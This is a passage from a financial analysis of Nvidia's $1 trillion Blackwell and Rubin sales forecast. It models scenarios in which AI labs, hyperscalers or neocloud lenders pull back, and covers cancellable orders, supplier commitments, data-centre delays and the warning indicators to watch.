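A late fall in sales would reduce the forecast total less than an early one. Suppose Nvidia's revenue grows steadily from quarter to quarter and stays on track until the end of July 2027. Nvidia would then need about $175 billion of Blackwell and Rubin sales in the last five months, or $8 billion a week. Weekly sales could fall 30% from their July level, to slightly below the weekly rate Nvidia expects for the January 2027 quarter, and the total would still reach $1 trillion.

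The next table applies this arithmetic to three possible cuts. Each starts in February 2027, and no other customer takes the unwanted chips.

| What happens | Sales lost by December 2027 | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|
| One large lab halves its commitments | $37 billion | $1.11 trillion |
| Hyperscalers hold 2027 spending at its 2026 level | $145 billion | $1.00 trillion |
| Lenders stop funding neoclouds | $135 billion | $1.01 trillion |
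| Hyperscalers and lenders both pull back | $280 billion | $0.87 trillion |

### One lab halves its commitments

OpenAI is more likely than Anthropic to need such a cut, because it has less money to spare. If OpenAI accounts for half of the $185 billion that Nvidia can expect from the labs in fiscal 2028 and cuts that amount in half, Nvidia would lose $46 billion over the year, $37 billion of it before the forecast ends. Even if all the labs stopped buying, the total would still come to almost $1 trillion, as long as nobody else reacted.

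Other companies would react, because OpenAI's suppliers have raised money based on its contracts. Halving those contracts would cut Oracle's $664 billion backlog by $150 billion and Microsoft's by $125 billion. CoreWeave could lose up to $11 billion, less whatever it has already delivered.

If OpenAI gave up sites that had no computers yet, Oracle would not need the racks and Nvidia would lose the sale. If OpenAI instead paid half the agreed rent on installed racks, Nvidia would keep its money and Oracle would bear the loss. Oracle needs three years of full rent to recover what it pays Nvidia, so at half the rent it would need six years, one more than the contract reportedly lasts.

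CoreWeave's financing vehicles would also collect less rent, and the parent company has guaranteed nearly all of their loans. The parent would face claims on those guarantees in a year when CoreWeave already has $11 billion of principal to repay.

Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio would cost it nothing at first, because no lease there has begun. But Nvidia owns shares in both OpenAI and CoreWeave, and it has promised minimum payments to neoclouds that might then have empty capacity. One decision by OpenAI could therefore reduce Nvidia's chip sales to several customers, cut the value of its shares and increase what it owes neoclouds within a few months.

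### Hyperscalers hold spending flat

If hyperscalers kept their budgets flat and gave Nvidia the same share, they would spend about $220 billion with it in fiscal 2028, about $165 billion less than the $385 billion Nvidia's guidance implies. The three-year total would then be almost exactly $1 trillion, provided all other buyers kept to the guided pace.

Because spending rose throughout 2026, keeping the yearly total flat would require hyperscalers to cut spending from current levels. To buy only $220 billion in fiscal 2028, they would have to spend about 12% less each week than Nvidia's guidance implies for the January 2027 quarter. If they held spending at that quarter's rate, the total would be about $1.03 trillion.

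Nvidia could lose more than its usual share, because buildings and leases are harder to postpone than chips. It could lose less if hyperscalers were limiting their spending only to please shareholders. They would still have about $2 trillion of contracts to fulfill and could rent more capacity from neoclouds, which would buy some of the chips instead.

That alternative disappears if the hyperscalers cut orders because the labs need less computing power. The labs also rent from neoclouds, so the neoclouds would order less too. Nvidia's guarantees would then start to matter, even though none covers a hyperscaler.

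### Lenders stop funding neoclouds

Neoclouds probably make up about 70% of ACIE revenue. At that share, Nvidia's guidance implies that they would buy roughly $180 billion of Blackwell and Rubin chips between February and December 2027. If debt funds three-quarters of those purchases, and neoclouds lose that funding and can't replace it, Nvidia would lose about $135 billion in sales.

This assumption is pessimistic, because lenders have already signed loans that pay out as equipment arrives. If those loans supported purchases until August, the loss would be closer to $75 billion. Hyperscalers could also buy the chips themselves for contracts in which they are the tenant.

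A neocloud that couldn't finish a data center could soon lose customers, since contracts such as OpenAI's with CoreWeave let the customer cancel after certain delays. Such cancellations would shrink CoreWeave's backlog even if its customers still wanted all the chips.

Nvidia's direct payments would be small by comparison. It could owe up to $6 billion in minimum payments in fiscal 2028 and perhaps $2 billion of guaranteed rent, less than two weeks of profit at the October quarter's rate. It might be tempted to offer more support to save the sales, but replacing the lenders completely would take about $135 billion in eleven months, more than twice the $56.6 billion of cash and debt securities it held in July.

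If hyperscalers held spending flat at the same time, the total would be about $870 billion, and Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2028 would be slightly lower than the year before. A miss of more than $100 billion would therefore require Nvidia to almost stop growing.

### Would other customers take the chips?

Kress's claim that chips one customer declines can go to another has some support. Capacity has changed hands in a similar way at least three times:

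- In March 2025, analysts at TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had given up about two gigawatts of planned data centers in the United States and Europe. They said Meta had taken over some of the American capacity and Google some of the rest.
- The same month, Semafor reported that Microsoft had declined an option to buy almost $12 billion of extra capacity from CoreWeave, and that OpenAI had taken it.
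- In 2026 SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

Each time, a single company withdrew for its own reasons while its rivals were short of computing power. These examples are good evidence that Nvidia could cope if OpenAI lost customers to Anthropic, but little evidence of what would happen if investors turned against both.

The transfers also helped landlords and lenders more than they helped Nvidia. Microsoft gave up data center space, which Google can fill with its own TPUs. At Colossus 1, Anthropic got chips that Nvidia had already sold, when it might otherwise have ordered new ones. To meet its forecast, Nvidia needs buyers for chips it has not yet delivered, and those buyers need money, electricity and buildings that can cool the chips.

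Nvidia's experience with China shows that some of its chips are hard to redirect. After the US imposed a licensing requirement in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and supplies it had agreed to buy, because few customers outside China had reason to want them. The H200 is an ordinary Hopper chip, but Nvidia still took a $0.4 billion charge on it in the first half of fiscal 2027, according to its quarterly report. By then, most customers elsewhere wanted Blackwell. Unwanted Blackwell and Rubin systems would be much easier to sell, though not for long if a newer generation was about to arrive.

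In August, Nvidia's unmet demand for the following year was nearly $120 billion. That is more than twice what it would need to replace the $46 billion lost if OpenAI halved its commitments, but not enough to replace the roughly $165 billion it would lose in a year if either hyperscalers or lenders pulled back. Some of the waiting customers would also be among the companies making the cuts. If hyperscalers make up the same share of unmet demand as of current sales, a freeze in their budgets would leave only about $53 billion of that demand.

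### Can customers cancel their orders?

Nvidia has long warned in its annual reports that most of its sales are based on purchase orders that customers can cancel, change or delay at short notice without penalty. The company has not published its customers' contracts, and the large agreements it has signed with some investment-grade customers may be stricter. But an order seems to be a weaker commitment than it sounds, so the split between orders and forecasts in Huang's $1 trillion may matter little.

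Customers would lose little in advance payments if they canceled their orders. In July, Nvidia held $2.8 billion in advance payments for products it had not yet delivered. That was up from $160 million in January, but equal to only about 3% of the July quarter's revenue.

The chip shortage probably does more than the contracts to keep customers from canceling. A cloud company that cancels may have to wait many months for new chips while its rivals sign up tenants. If supply caught up with demand, customers would lose much less by canceling, and orders that had looked firm for two years might shrink within a quarter.

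### What Nvidia owes its suppliers

Nvidia has less freedom to cancel than its customers do. To secure parts and manufacturing capacity, it has made much larger promises to its own suppliers:

| Date | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The first two figures come from Fortune (2026), and the last from EconoTimes. Memory accounted for $160 billion of the July total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. The main suppliers are Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*, a Korean news report). Kress attributed that quarter's jump to rising memory costs, so part of it reflects higher prices rather than more chips.

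The commitments extend well beyond the period covered by Huang's forecast. Of the July total, $92 billion was due by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028 and $88 billion in fiscal 2029. In November Nvidia announced further agreements, including one with Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker. Substrates are the layered bases that connect chips to circuit boards. Kinsus plans to expand its capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production will start in the second half of 2027, and the full capacity is due in the third quarter of 2028.

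At the profit margins Kress has forecast, producing everything Nvidia expects to sell from November 2026 to January 2028 will cost about $240 billion. The company has promised its suppliers about $150 billion more than that. Such large commitments are good evidence that Nvidia believes its customers' forecasts, but they would also be expensive for Nvidia if those forecasts turned out to be too high.

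Nvidia's possible losses depend on how quickly it could adjust its purchases. In its report, Nvidia says it can cancel, reschedule or change some agreements before it places firm orders, perhaps at a cost, but warns that it may be unable to reduce its commitments if demand disappoints. If revenue grew by only 35% in fiscal 2028, Nvidia would need about $47 billion less in parts and manufacturing than it now expects. It could use many of the parts a year later, so the final loss would probably be much smaller than that.

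A worse outcome could resemble that of Cisco, Burry's preferred comparison. When its customers stopped ordering in early 2001, Cisco took a charge of about $2.25 billion for excess inventory, almost half of that quarter's revenue. The same share of Nvidia's revenue in its October quarter would be about $55 billion, slightly less than its profit that quarter.

Nvidia could also overpay for memory it does use. John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, told Gerut that the company had probably locked in prices through long-term agreements. Fixed prices help while the market is rising, but Nvidia buys so much memory that cutting its orders could push prices down. If prices fell by 30%, it would pay $48 billion more than the market price for the $160 billion of memory.

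Nvidia would also lose sales, which would matter more than these costs. At its expected margin, missing its fiscal 2028 guidance by $170 billion would reduce its gross profit by more than $120 billion.

### Delays that are not lost demand

Nvidia's sales could also fall short if its customers' data centers are late. In its quarterly report, Nvidia lists power shortages, slow permits, government action and local opposition as possible causes of delay, and says customers may postpone purchases if they have nowhere to install the chips.

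Huang's forecast has a fixed end date, so a delay of a few weeks can count as a miss. If a one-gigawatt campus takes its Vera Rubin systems in February 2028 instead of November 2027, the three-year total falls by up to $40 billion, although Nvidia still makes the sale. Delays to about 3.6 gigawatts would use up the $145 billion margin unless customers with finished buildings took the systems instead. At $40 billion per gigawatt, customers would have to buy systems for about 15 gigawatts in those eleven months to meet Nvidia's guidance, and about 11 to meet the forecast.

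Each cause of delay affects Nvidia differently:

| Cause | What happens to the chips | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| No power or building | They wait, or go to a customer with a finished site | Late openings while rents for working chips stay high |
| Shortage of memory or other parts | Nvidia can't make them yet | Little unsold stock and long waiting times |
| Local opposition | They wait for another site, or the customer drops the project | Refused permits and abandoned sites |
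| Less demand for AI | No one needs them | Falling rents, canceled orders and rising stock |

A long delay can turn into lost demand. Interest keeps accruing on a half-built data center, and its tenant may have the right to leave. The project may then need new financing at a time when lenders are more cautious.

Delays in finishing data centers may not affect Nvidia's revenue immediately, because racks could pile up at server makers or in warehouses while Nvidia reports record sales. New orders would fall later, when customers started using the racks they had stockpiled.

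### Where trouble would appear first

A few published figures should give earlier warning than Nvidia's revenue:

| Figure | Latest level | Worrying change |
|---|---|---|
| Yield on CoreWeave's 2031 notes | 17.9% (25 November) | A similar rise for loans backed by a hyperscaler's rent |
| Rents for AI chips | CoreWeave raised prices by about 25% in July | A sustained fall, especially on long contracts |
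| Anthropic's revenue | $17.0 billion (September quarter) | Growth below about 18% a quarter |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending plans | Up to $828 billion for 2026 | Plans for 2027 that are no higher |
| Nvidia's inventory | $31.6 billion (July) | Faster growth than sales |

Bond yields and rents should move first, since they change daily. Rents may already have started to fall. In early December CNBC referred to falling computing prices and noted that some cloud providers were heavily in debt, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia misses Friday deadline to file its 10-Q* (2026). That summary gave no figures, so the fall could be small or limited to older chips.

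The hyperscalers' budgets, due mostly in late January and February 2027, will matter most for the forecast. Nvidia's inventory will change later, but it would help distinguish a shortage from a glut. It equaled about 119 days of production costs in July, up from about 114 in January, which is not a worrying increase.

Nvidia's share price has been a poor guide to its sales. When the company raised its growth forecast on 17 November, its shares had fallen by more than 36% over the previous month (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). Investors were reacting to Huang's resignation and the wider sell-off in AI shares. The cost of insuring Nvidia's debt against default more than doubled in July, from 0.40% to 0.82% a year, but that followed reports of the proposed $250 billion guarantee for OpenAI.

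Full inventory and receivables figures for October are not yet available because Nvidia missed the deadline for its quarterly report on 4 December. It blamed material weaknesses in its financial controls, flaws serious enough to let a significant error through, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). Nvidia also told investors to stop relying on its earlier assessments of those controls. Its auditor, PwC, had found the controls sound, but that opinion no longer holds either, Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. This does not establish that Nvidia's revenue figures are wrong, but the October results used in these calculations could still change.
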